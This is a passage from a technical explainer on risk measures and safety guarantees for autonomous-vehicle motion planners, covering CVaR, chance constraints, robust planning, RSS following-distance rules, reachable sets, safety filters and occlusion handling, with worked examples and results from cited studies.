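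A popular measure that adds the variance to the average cost fails the first test. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with four equally likely outcomes, in which one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller is never worse, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44, because the second controller's costs vary less. A robot using this measure would therefore pick the worse controller. Majumdar and Pavone state in their summary that the measure satisfies only law invariance, but it also satisfies translation invariance, since adding a fixed cost leaves the variance unchanged.

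Value at risk is not subadditive, meaning that the risk of two manoeuvres together can exceed the sum of their separate risks. Suppose a car plans two merges, each with an independent 4% chance of a loss of 100. The 95% value at risk of each merge is zero, but the chance that at least one goes wrong is 7.8%, so the value at risk of the two together is 100. A planner that checked one manoeuvre at a time would measure no risk. CVaR, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes, is 80 for each merge and about 103 for both, which is less than the sum of 160, so it is subadditive in this example.

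Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit every task. A humanoid robot that has to keep its body upright and its gaze on a target can't do one without the other, so it's unclear what the separate risks would mean. Merges are easier to separate, and comonotone additivity seems right for them. If one fault in the forecasting network would spoil both merges, as it could for cars that share software, the CVaR of the pair is 160, the sum of their separate CVaRs.

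Law invariance is more debatable than it looks. It requires two plans with the same distribution of costs to get the same score, even if one endangers the passenger and the other a pedestrian. Majumdar and Pavone think the axiom should hold for any robot, but that is reasonable only if the costs already reflect who gets hurt. The assumption that all costs are in money means somebody has to put a price on each injury.

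Expected cost, worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms. Every other measure that satisfies them is a weighted average of CVaRs with different tail sizes. Banking regulators made a similar choice in 2014, when the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with CVaR in its market risk guidelines.

### Limits on the chance of a collision

A chance constraint rejects any plan whose probability of a bad event is above a set limit $\Delta$, rather than scoring the plan. Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025) show in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that this is equivalent to a limit on value at risk. If a positive loss means the car is unsafe, requiring the 99% value at risk to be at most zero is the same as requiring the car to be safe with at least 99% probability.

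The limit should apply to the whole plan, but planners usually calculate the chance of a collision separately for each moment. If $C_t$ is a collision at step $t$, the total is never more than the sum:

$$P(C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots \cup C_T) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(C_t)$$

A planner that keeps the sum below $\Delta$ therefore keeps the true probability below $\Delta$. With 50 steps and a limit of 1%, it could allow 0.02% at each step.

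The sum of the collision probabilities at each time step is often far too high, because it counts the same collision many times. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a pedestrian will step out, and if she does, her path overlaps with the car's for ten steps. Each of those steps has a collision probability of 0.5%, so the sum is 5%. The true probability is still 0.5%, because all ten overlaps depend on whether she steps out. A planner with a limit of 1% would reject this plan, although its true risk is half the limit.

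Many planners avoid adding up the risks. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) describes the usual constraint as one that applies to each time step separately. Such a constraint can allow a high risk over the whole plan. If the risks at 50 steps were independent and each were 1%, the chance of a collision during the plan would be about 40%.

Chang and colleagues set a budget for the number of steps, within a sliding window of recent ones, in which the car can fall short of a safety margin. A few are acceptable because the car builds up a reserve during the good steps, but when the count reaches a limit, a stricter controller based on CVaR takes over. In their hardest simulations, the car's estimate of a pedestrian's position could be off by 5 metres, and 94% to 96% of 300 runs ended without a collision. The tests covered errors in position, so they don't show how well the budget works when the car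 misjudges the pedestrian's intention.

### Same probability, different injuries

A chance constraint limits the probability of a collision, regardless of its severity. Suppose two plans each have a 0.1% chance of hitting a pedestrian, one at 5 mph and the other at 30 mph. The constraint treats them as equally acceptable, even though the faster car has 36 times as much kinetic energy. The constraint also does not favor braking once a collision is unavoidable, because braking then changes only the impact speed.

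Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, replaced a chance constraint with CVaR partly for this reason. In each sampled future, their planner measures how far the gap to another road user falls short of a safe distance. It then penalizes the average shortfall in the worst 10% of futures. CVaR accounts for severity only if the quantity it averages does. Here that quantity is a shortfall in distance, so the planner can distinguish a near miss from a direct hit, but not a slow impact from a fast one.

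### A planner with a risk limit

Huang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, added a chance constraint to a POMDP. Their planner looks for the policy $\pi$ with the lowest expected cost that also satisfies

$$P\Big(\bigcup_{t=k}^{k+H}\text{near collision at } t \;\Big|\; b_k, \pi\Big) \le \Delta$$

where $b_k$ is the current belief about the other drivers' manoeuvres and $H$ is the number of decisions the plan looks ahead. The limit covers the whole plan, so the planner doesn't have to divide it among the steps. It searches a belief tree and cuts off any branch that would break the limit.

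The planner was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, the car had to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that might slow down to let it turn. In the other, it changed lanes among three slower cars. People first drove the other cars with a steering wheel and pedals so that the planner could learn what each manoeuvre looks like. Each result comes from 1,000 trials, and the times are averages over the trials without a collision.

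| Planner | Left turn: no collision | Time | Lane change: no collision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All manoeuvres equally likely | 100% | 9.60 s | 100% | 26.74 s |
| Assumes the most convenient manoeuvre | 56.8% | 4.80 s | 28.6% | 19.20 s |
| Goes when the other car brakes | 82.1% | 8.87 s | Not tested | Not tested |
| Risk limit of 0.1% | 100% | 8.64 s | 100% | 24.67 s |
| Risk limit of 1% | Not listed | Not listed | 99.8% | 23.19 s |

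The planner with the 0.1% limit was about a second faster on the left turn than the most cautious one, because it detected when the oncoming car was slowing. A looser limit let the car turn sooner, on less evidence. With a limit of 100%, the planner behaved like the one that always assumed the other car would yield.

These trials can't confirm that the planner kept to its 0.1% limit. A planner with a true risk of exactly 0.1% would complete 1,000 trials without a collision 37% of the time. The guarantee also depends on well-calibrated forecasts and on perfect sensors, which the simulation provided. To save time, the planner ignored possible states with a probability below 0.01%, but ten such states could together add as much risk as the entire limit allows.

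Planning took 0.19 seconds with three other cars and considered only the next two decisions. The risk limit also applies to each new plan separately, so risk can accumulate over a trip. If a trip included 1,000 separate situations with a risk of 0.1% each, the chance of at least one near collision would be 63%. Estimating the risk of a whole trip therefore also requires knowing how many risky situations it contains.

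### Plans that contradict themselves

Applying CVaR to a sequence of decisions leads to a problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a pedestrian will be waiting at the next crosswalk. If she is there, the car can wait, at a cost of 2, or go, with a 3% chance of an emergency stop at a cost of 10. If nobody is there, the cost is zero. The planner minimizes CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes.

Before the crosswalk comes into view, going has a 1.5% chance of a loss of 10, so its CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes is 1.5. Waiting has a 50% chance of a loss of 2, so its CVaR is 2, and the car plans to go. Once the car sees the pedestrian, going has a 3% chance of a loss of 10, so its CVaR rises to 3. The CVaR of waiting is still 2, so the car decides to wait instead.

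A car that plans using the worst 10% of outcomes may decide to go, then reverse that decision when it detects a pedestrian, even though the plan already allowed for one. This is called time inconsistency. It happens because the worst 10% is first taken from all the possible situations, and then only from those with a pedestrian. Expected cost doesn't have this problem, and would favour going both times. The reversal matters because the car may have kept up its speed in order to go, and then has to brake harder.

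Majumdar and Pavone recommend measuring risk one step at a time, from the end of the plan backwards:

$$\rho_k = Z_k + \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z_{k+1} + \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_{k+2} + \dots)\big)$$

In the crosswalk example, a planner using this nested measure first considers the situation in which the pedestrian is there, and decides that the car should wait. It then plans the earlier steps with that choice fixed, so the car sticks to it. But the result is hard to interpret. After three steps, the calculation may cover only the worst 10% of the worst 10% of the worst 10%, or one outcome in a thousand. A driver who wanted moderate caution would get something close to worst-case planning.

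### Tail risk when the state is hidden

A POMDP planner faces risk from uncertainty about both the current state and what will happen later. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) compares three places to apply CVaR.

The first is the total cost of the plan, which is what a passenger would care about, but using it can lead to the contradiction at the crosswalk. The planner also has to track the whole distribution of total costs, so it can't use the ordinary Bellman equation.

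The nested version puts CVaR inside that equation and applies it to the car's possible future beliefs. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026), by the same two researchers, adapted POMCPOW and two other planners to use this version. The bound on the estimation error can grow by a factor of $1/\alpha$ at every step, so for the worst 10% it can grow by a factor of 100,000 over five steps.

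Their newer method applies CVaR only to the cost of each step:

$$V_t(b) = \min_a \Big\{\underset{s \sim b}{\text{CVaR}_\alpha}\big[c(s,a)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(b')\big]\Big\}$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $b'$ is the next belief. If a car's belief assigns a 10% probability to someone being in its path, it scores driving on as if someone were certainly there. Only the first term differs from an ordinary POMDP, so existing planners can use the method by changing how they calculate the cost.

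Pariente and Indelman tested this on four small problems, none of them about driving, with 500 runs for each result. These are the average numbers of dangerous events per run for three versions of POMCPOW:

| Problem | Expected cost | Nested CVaR | CVaR of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering past obstacles | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing an object past an obstacle | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Chasing a target near danger zones | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
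| Pac-Man with two ghosts | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The chase is the clearest example of how an average can hide risk. Each step in a danger zone earned 10 points 90% of the time and lost 90 points 10% of the time. The average is zero, so entering the zone did not lower the ordinary planner's expected score. In the pushing task, however, the step-by-step version reached its goal in only 33% of runs, compared with 64% for the ordinary planner and 71% for the nested one. The goal was close to the obstacle, and the step-by-step version often gave up.

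Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that their method can underestimate risk that builds up over a trip. It guards against what the car doesn't know at each step, but not against the chance of learning something bad and then incurring losses repeatedly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the driver ahead is aggressive. The car will identify the driver's type before incurring any loss, and an aggressive driver will then cause a loss of 4 at each of five steps. The worst 10% of trips therefore have a total loss of 20. But once the car knows the driver's type, no step contains any hidden risk, so CVaR changes nothing. The planner averages over the two possibilities as usual and, ignoring the discount, gets 2.

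### When the forecast itself is wrong

All these measures take the forecast's probabilities as given. Distributionally robust planning assumes that they may be wrong. It considers every distribution within some distance of the forecast, called the ambiguity set, and picks the plan that does best under the worst of them:

$$\min_\pi \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[C(\pi)\big], \qquad \mathcal{U} = \Big\{Q : \tfrac12\sum_i |Q_i - P_i| \le \varepsilon\Big\}$$

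$P$ is the forecast, $C(\pi)$ is the cost of the plan, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of probability that the forecast may have assigned to the wrong outcomes. CVaR is a special case. For plan A, averaging the cost over the worst 5% of outcomes gives the same result as letting an opponent multiply any outcome's probability by up to 20, which raises the chance of a collision from 1% to 20% and the expected cost to 20.

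If the forecast probability that the pedestrian at the kerb will cross is 0.05%, the car can go without slowing. With $\varepsilon$ set at 1%, the planner has to allow for a probability of 1.05%. The expected loss is then 10.5 for going and about 1.2 for slowing, so the car slows. This helps protect against calibration errors in the range where they are hardest to detect. But the car will now slow for every pedestrian, however low the forecast probability, because the planner never uses a crossing probability below 1%.

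For positions, planners often use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one forecast into another, so shifting a forecast by half a metre is a small change. *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* (2025) argues that the set of forecasts considered should also depend on what the ego vehicle does, since people respond to it.

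Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to drivers' intentions in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*. A network forecasts whether each nearby driver will keep going, speed up, slow down or change lanes. The planner learns by trial and error in simulated traffic, and the training scores each situation by the worst combination of intentions in the ambiguity set. The set grows when the forecasts are uncertain, especially those for the nearest cars.

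On a three-lane road, this robust planner completed every trip without a collision, compared with 98% and 96% for two planners that treated their forecasts as certain. With the forecasts but without the robust scoring, the car drove quickly but had more collisions. A simple rule-based planner also had no collisions, but took about 10% longer than the robust one. In traffic with many aggressive drivers, the robust planner was the slowest, taking 20.9 time steps, compared with 19.5 for the rule-based planner and 18.2 for a learning planner without forecasts.

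The weak point is the size of the set, which Cheng and colleagues base on the forecast's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across the possible intentions. A confidently wrong forecast has low entropy, so the planner gets little protection when a mistaken forecast makes it most necessary. When two intentions are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69, which lets the worst case shift 69% of the probability. The planner then prepares for the worst intention almost regardless of the forecast.

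Ham and Ahn (2025), in *DRO-EDL-MPC*, tested what happens when a network meets something it wasn't trained on. Their simulated car had to drive around a stationary obstacle. In the easy test, the obstacle was a car. In the hard one, it was a motorcycle, although the network had learned only cars, and the laser sensor was at an unfamiliar height. Each result comes from 100 runs:

| Planner | Easy: reached goal | Hard: reached goal | Hard: collided |
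|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate of the position | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CVaR | 93% | 72% | 28% |
| Robust, fixed set | 29% | 65% | 2% |
| Robust, set grows with the network's doubt | 100% | 95% | 2% |

CVaR greatly reduced collisions but still relied on a distribution that was wrong. The fixed set prevented most of the remaining collisions but failed most of the easy runs, partly because the planner could find no plan that met its constraint. Adjusting the set worked best in both tests, but it depends on a network that can detect when a situation is unlike its training data. In these tests, the network had to do this only for the position of an object that never moved. Detecting that a driver's intention is unfamiliar may be harder.

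### How many futures a planner has to sample

Planners usually estimate risk by sampling possible futures and counting collisions. If 3,000 samples contain no collision, the planner can be 95% confident that the true probability is below 0.1%. Lower limits need far more samples:

| Collision probability | Samples needed to rule it out with 95% confidence | Chance that 200 samples include a collision |
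|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 18% |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 0.2% |

These numbers are for one plan, and a car that replans ten times a second has a tenth of a second to compare several. Measuring a risk takes more samples than ruling it out. The planner needs about 100,000 samples to estimate a probability of 0.1% with a typical error of 10% of that value. Pariente and Indelman's tests represented the belief with 200 samples and allowed four seconds for each decision.

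Meng and colleagues use only ten sampled futures. The worst 10% of ten futures is a single future, so their CVaR at each moment is the largest shortfall in the sample. A future with a 1% chance is missing from ten samples 90% of the time. They argue that a small sample is enough because vehicles have only a few likely paths, and their tests with 5, 10 and 20 samples gave success rates of 94%, 96% and 95%. With 100 scenarios in each test, those differences are too small to distinguish from chance, and a test of that size would rarely include the unusual behaviour that a larger sample is meant to capture.

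On the same Waymo scenarios, a planner that used only its single best prediction succeeded 67% of the time. On Argoverse 2, it succeeded 93% of the time, about the same as the new planner's 92%. The two planners used different forecasting networks, so the large difference on Waymo's data may not come from CVaR alone. In both tests, the other road users followed their recorded paths.

A planner can use far fewer samples by deliberately choosing rare cases, as Hi-Drive does with dangerous cut-ins. If a driver has a 0.1% chance of running a red light, 100 sampled futures in which the driver runs it can estimate the danger as well as more than 100,000 ordinary ones. But the 0.1% probability must be known in advance, and the planner's designers must have anticipated that drivers might run red lights.

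## Can a car be safe whatever people do?

A planner can also work without probabilities. It assumes limits on what other people might do, such as how hard they can brake or how fast they can run, and accepts only plans that stay safe for everything within those limits. It needs the limits because no car can be safe against every possible action.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) shows why a car can't be safe whatever people do. A car in the middle of a busy highway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, has nowhere to go if a driver alongside swerves into it. Avoiding such positions altogether would mean "staying in the parking lot". The three researchers, who worked at the driving-systems company Mobileye, set the more modest goal that a car should never cause a collision and should make up for other people's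 reasonable mistakes when it can.

### A rule for following distance

Their model is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Its simplest rule sets how far a car must stay behind the one in front:

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes that the rear car might accelerate at up to $a$ during that time and will then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and that the front car might brake at up to $b_{\max}$. The symbol $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

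Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 4. The front car might brake at 8. The rear car covers 7.9 metres and reaches 16.5 metres per second before it starts braking, then covers another 34.0 metres while braking. The front car stops in 14.1 metres. The rear car therefore has to stay at least 27.8 metres behind, a gap of about 1.9 seconds.

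The result depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 27.8 m |
| Front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 30.7 m |
| Front car might stop instantly | 41.9 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 16.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or harder | 10.8 m |

Long gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 metres long, a lane with 27.8-metre gaps carries about 1,640 cars an hour at this speed, compared with 2,700 if drivers leave one-second gaps.

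When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking restores a safe gap or stops the car before it can hit anything. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the rule for following in a lane.

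The automated car is ready for the driver ahead to brake at any rate up to an assumed limit, so it doesn't need to predict whether that driver intends to brake. But if the limit is 8 m/s² and the driver brakes at 10 m/s², the automated car could hit the vehicle ahead at about 4.7 metres per second if it brakes no harder than its own minimum of 4 m/s².

### What counts as reasonable

RSS extends the same reasoning to cutting in, junctions and pedestrians. One of its principles is that right of way is "given, not taken", so a car with a green light must still brake for someone already in its path if it has room. It must also swerve or brake to avoid a collision caused by another driver's mistake, if doing so doesn't cause a different collision.

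RSS's rules for a pedestrian at the kerb depend on who has priority. On a residential street she has priority, so the car has to be cautious around her. At a crosswalk where she has a red light, the car may assume she will stay on the pavement, so it can pass at normal speed. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, RSS doesn't hold it responsible for hitting her. In the earlier kerb example, a 10% chance that she would cross was a good reason to slow down. RSS doesn't use that probability, so a car could follow RSS's rules and still hit people whose crossing it had good reason to expect.

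*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS is meant to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, and that this boundary depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numerical limits for the same reason. Assuming a higher limit on how hard other drivers might brake covers more of what they might do, but makes the car more defensive.

The engineering association IEEE published a standard on such limits, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. IEEE (2022) calls behaviour reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard covers a set of common situations and lists the quantities that developers must limit in each. When a car follows another vehicle, the only such quantity is how hard that vehicle might brake. For a pedestrian near a crosswalk, the quantities include her speed,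 how quickly she might turn and her response time. The standard has a separate list for hidden road users at a junction.

The standard leaves the values of these limits to developers, and a companion document from 2024 gives guidance on choosing them. According to the IEEE working group's page, *WG*, the standard doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction and doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. In January 2022, the group knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. A German rule let a car assume that vehicles in front would brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule treated an automated car's own braking as an emergency manoeuvre if it exceeded 5 m/s².

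### Reachable sets

A planner can calculate everywhere another road user could be, called the reachable set, instead of following a separate rule for each situation. Suppose a car ahead is moving at 10 metres per second and could brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3. After one second it will have moved between 6 and 11.5 metres, and after two seconds between 6.25 and 26 metres. If the ego vehicle's planned position never overlaps the reachable set at any moment, the two can't collide unless the other driver exceeds the assumed braking or acceleration limits.

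Althoff and Dolan used this method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014). But in dense traffic, the regions soon grow to cover the whole road, so the planner has to reject every comfortable path longer than a few seconds.

Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, avoid this problem by verifying only the start of the planned path and an emergency manoeuvre that follows it. The manoeuvre has to avoid everything that other road users could legally do, and end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a permitted place. The car carries on if it can verify a new path and a new emergency manoeuvre, and otherwise carries out the manoeuvre it has already verified. As long as the car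 starts safe and the limits hold, it always has a safe option.

This resembles a contingency plan with a shared opening, except that the emergency branch has to work for every legal action other road users might take, not just the likely ones. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this goal "legal safety", meaning that the car doesn't cause a collision as long as others obey traffic rules.

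The emergency manoeuvre starts as late as possible, so that the system interferes little with normal driving. A car that brakes gently in an emergency has to keep further away from other people beforehand, because their reachable sets have more time to grow while it stops. From 15 metres per second, stopping takes 7.5 seconds at 2 metres per second squared but less than 4 seconds at 4. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 metres per second squared as a compromise between comfort in an emergency and caution the rest of the time.

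### Overriding the planner

A safety filter checks the planner's command and replaces it if it is unsafe. The planner can then be anything, including a neural network that nobody fully understands. *SanDRA* (2025) applies such a filter to a language model that suggests driving actions. The filter goes through the suggestions in order and takes the first one that passes the reachable-set check.

Pek and Althoff tested their filter on a BMW 7-series. In one experiment, they paired it with a planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car headed for a foam dummy vehicle without slowing, and the filter stopped it just in time. In another, the car swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movement into the road they had simulated. The car stayed safe in all 127 experiments, though real traffic is much less orderly.

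They also checked how often the filter would interfere with ordinary driving. On an afternoon in March 2019, a person drove the BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route near Munich in commuter traffic. The researchers then ran the filter on the recordings. On the drive with the most interventions, it made 6,157 checks and accepted the driver's action in 98.36% of them. These are the reasons for the other 101:

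| Reason | Checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Filter didn't know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find an existing safe manoeuvre | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

The 54 unjustified interventions were 0.87% of the checks, or about 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive if the checks were evenly spaced. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. That is a small disruption, and adding the right-of-way rules to the filter would remove most of it. But the filter never controlled the car on this route, so the study couldn't measure how drivers behind would have reacted to unexpected braking.

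Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, tested a lighter filter in 50 simulated scenarios. It replaced the planner's path only if the predicted clearance was negative and a better path was available. The filter left the planner's path unchanged 93.2% of the time, and the average driving score fell only from 0.944 to 0.940, mostly because of slower progress. However, the average minimum clearance rose by less than 2 centimetres, which could easily be due to chance.

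### People behind parked cars

A filter that considers only visible road users will let a car drive quickly past a parked van with a child behind it. To prevent this, the car can assume that someone might be in any space it can't see, and drive slowly enough to stop if they emerge. If it can see $s$ metres ahead, takes $\delta$ seconds to respond and brakes at $b$, it has to satisfy

$$v\delta + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \le -b\delta + \sqrt{b^2\delta^2 + 2bs}$$

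With a response time of 0.2 seconds, the highest safe speeds are:

| Sight distance | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 12 mph | 14 mph | 17 mph |
| 10 m | 18 mph | 20 mph | 25 mph |
| 15 m | 23 mph | 25 mph | 31 mph |
| 20 m | 27 mph | 29 mph | 37 mph |

On a 30 mph street where the car can never see more than 10 metres ahead, it must keep to 20 mph to be able to stop within that distance, braking at 5 metres per second squared. This adds about 3.6 seconds to every 100 metres compared with driving at 30 mph.

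The car can often improve its view by moving over. Suppose a child is standing a metre beyond the end of a parked van and half a metre in from its outer side. If a sensor at the front of the car passes 2 metres out from the van, it can first see the child from 5 metres away. If the car passes a metre further out, that distance rises to 7 metres and the safe speed rises from 14 to 17 mph.

Nyberg and colleagues compared three ways of handling hidden traffic in a simulated drive over the crest of a hill. The car's target speed was 15 metres per second, but near the crest it could see only 15 metres ahead. Braking at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it would need 25.5 metres to stop from that speed. To stop within the distance it could see, it could travel at no more than 11.3 metres per second.

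The planner that ignored hidden traffic kept up its speed and couldn't stop for a stationary car beyond the crest. Adding a safety filter prevented the collision, but the filter did nothing for two seconds and then braked hard, even when the road beyond was empty. The car then accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again. The paper's own contingency planner slowed down in advance, so the filter never had to intervene. Driving at 11.3 instead of 15 metres per second over 50 metres of limited sight takes about 1.1 seconds longer, which seems a small delay in exchange for avoiding both the collision and the hard braking.

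The simulation was easier than city streets because it had only one lane, and nobody in it could drive backwards or towards the car. Nyberg and colleagues list three collisions in which a driverless Waymo couldn't see the other car or cyclist in time. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a car in October 2023 and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in February 2024. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a turning car in April 2024. The only injuries reported were minor, and the reports don't assign blame.

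Assuming the worst about every hidden space can bring a car to a halt. At a blind junction, for example, some imaginable car is always going fast enough to hit anyone who pulls out. Planners use several ways to narrow the possibilities:

- They can put a speed limit on hidden vehicles. RSS does this, and it also lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly step out in front of it. That assumption keeps traffic moving past parked cars, but it removes exactly the danger that the child behind the van presents.
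- They can remember what they have seen. If the car has watched both ends of a hidden space since it was last visibly empty, and nobody has entered, it is still empty.
- They can weigh the danger. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) fills hidden areas with imaginary vehicles and sets the car's speed by the total risk they pose, ignoring any that couldn't reach its path in time.

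*OcclusionCBF* (2026) turns the worst-case approach into a filter for any controller. The filter calculates where hidden moving obstacles could go and checks that a backup manoeuvre would still avoid them.

*OnCue* (2026) tested planners against road users who emerged from hiding. In one set of 59 pedestrian tests, a basic car-following planner collided in 28.8%. A version that allowed for hidden people collided in 1.7%, and a generally more conservative version never collided. But in 16 tests that required more anticipation, the version that allowed for hidden people still collided in 25%. In another set, the basic planner hit the pedestrian in all 16 tests that left half a second to avoid her, but in at most 20% of those that left at least 1.5 seconds.

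### A certificate for the chosen path

Reachable sets protect against every movement within their assumed limits, however unlikely. Chang and Ahmed's certificate, from August 2026, gives a weaker guarantee but doesn't need limits on how people move. It combines conformal prediction, which sets a margin based on past prediction errors, with a geometric test of how close two vehicles come.

The test treats each vehicle as a rectangle and measures the gap between them along the car's length and across its width. It uses the larger of the two gaps, which never exceeds the true distance. For example, if two parallel cars, each 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, have centres 7 metres apart lengthwise and 3 metres apart sideways, the gaps are 2 metres and 1 metre. The test therefore gives 2 metres, while the true distance is 2.24 metres.

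At each planning step, the planner chooses one of 15 possible four-second paths, and the system predicts its smallest clearance, $\hat m$. To find out how far such predictions can be trusted, Chang and Ahmed ran the same procedure on 150 recorded drives and measured how much it overestimated the clearance each time. For a 90% guarantee, they took the 136th smallest of the 150 errors as a correction $\hat q$. The certified clearance for a new path is

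$$\hat c = \hat m - \hat q$$

If the predicted clearance is 2 metres and the correction is 1.43 metres, the certified minimum clearance is 0.57 metres. A path gets a safety certificate only if $\hat c$ is zero or more. Because the calibration includes the planner's choice of path, it also accounts for any tendency to choose paths with overoptimistic predictions.

Chang and Ahmed tested the certificates on another 150 drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They predicted the clearance either from a single forecast or from the average of the worst 10% of sampled futures (CVaR):

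| Prediction | Guarantee | Correction | Paths certified | Clearance at least as promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 90% | 1.43 m | 68.7% | 93.3% |
| CVaR | 90% | 0.03 m | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| Single forecast | 95% | 3.66 m | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| CVaR | 95% | 0.24 m | 84.0% | 97.3% |

CVaR is already cautious, so it needs a smaller correction, which lets the system certify more paths. At the 90% level, three of its 131 certified paths led to an overlap with another road user's recorded position, compared with one of 103 for the single forecast.

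The guarantee is an average over all drives, including those in which the path gets no certificate. If the system certified only one path in ten, every certificate could be wrong without breaking a 90% guarantee. Like any conformal margin, the guarantee also holds only when the mix of cases is the same as in the calibration data. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, the correction for the single forecast ranged from 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh to 2.70 metres in Singapore.

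The guarantee doesn't cover a car that drives by these certificates in traffic, since that would change the mix. The lighter filter in the 50 simulated scenarios used uncorrected clearances, so it had no such guarantee either. And 90% is a low standard for avoiding collisions. The method needs at least 999 calibration drives to guarantee that at most one drive in 1,000 breaks the bound, and almost a million for one in a million.

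### Where the uncertainty goes

Critics object that these methods move the uncertainty into the assumptions without reducing it. Pek and Althoff say this of RSS, arguing that it can't give strong guarantees because people don't always follow its common-sense rules. Their own guarantee has a similar weakness, since it covers only the actions their model allows. They set the maximum pedestrian speed at 2 metres per second, but a laboratory study in IEEE's overview recorded joggers at up to 4.

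Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that trying to show safety by driving experience alone is worse. They wanted self-driving cars to cause at most one death per billion hours of driving, and estimated that showing this would take about 30 billion miles. Developers would have to drive those miles again after a change to the planning software, whereas a proof about following distance still holds for any new planner that follows the rule.

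Other people can also check a stated assumption. Pek and Althoff's settings limit a pedestrian's acceleration to 0.6 metres per second squared. Someone standing at the kerb would then need 2.3 seconds to reach an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, but most people reach it in a step or two. Anyone who reads the settings can find this problem and ask for a higher limit. The same mistake would be much harder to find inside a neural network that predicts paths.

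This is a good argument for publishing the limits, but auditors can't find a limit that makes everyone safe. The pedestrian speeds in IEEE's overview range from an average of 1.5 metres per second at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. Allowing for 12.4 would make a car drive very slowly past every pavement, but a limit of 2 wouldn't cover a child running after a ball. Choosing a limit in between means deciding how rare a behaviour has to be before the car may ignore it, so the definition of "reasonably foreseeable" still depends on probability.

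Some assumptions are also harder to check than a top speed. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects people as soon as they enter its field of view, and IEEE's standard doesn't cover perception errors. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the car computes no reachable set for her, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid her.

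## How much progress should a car give up for safety?

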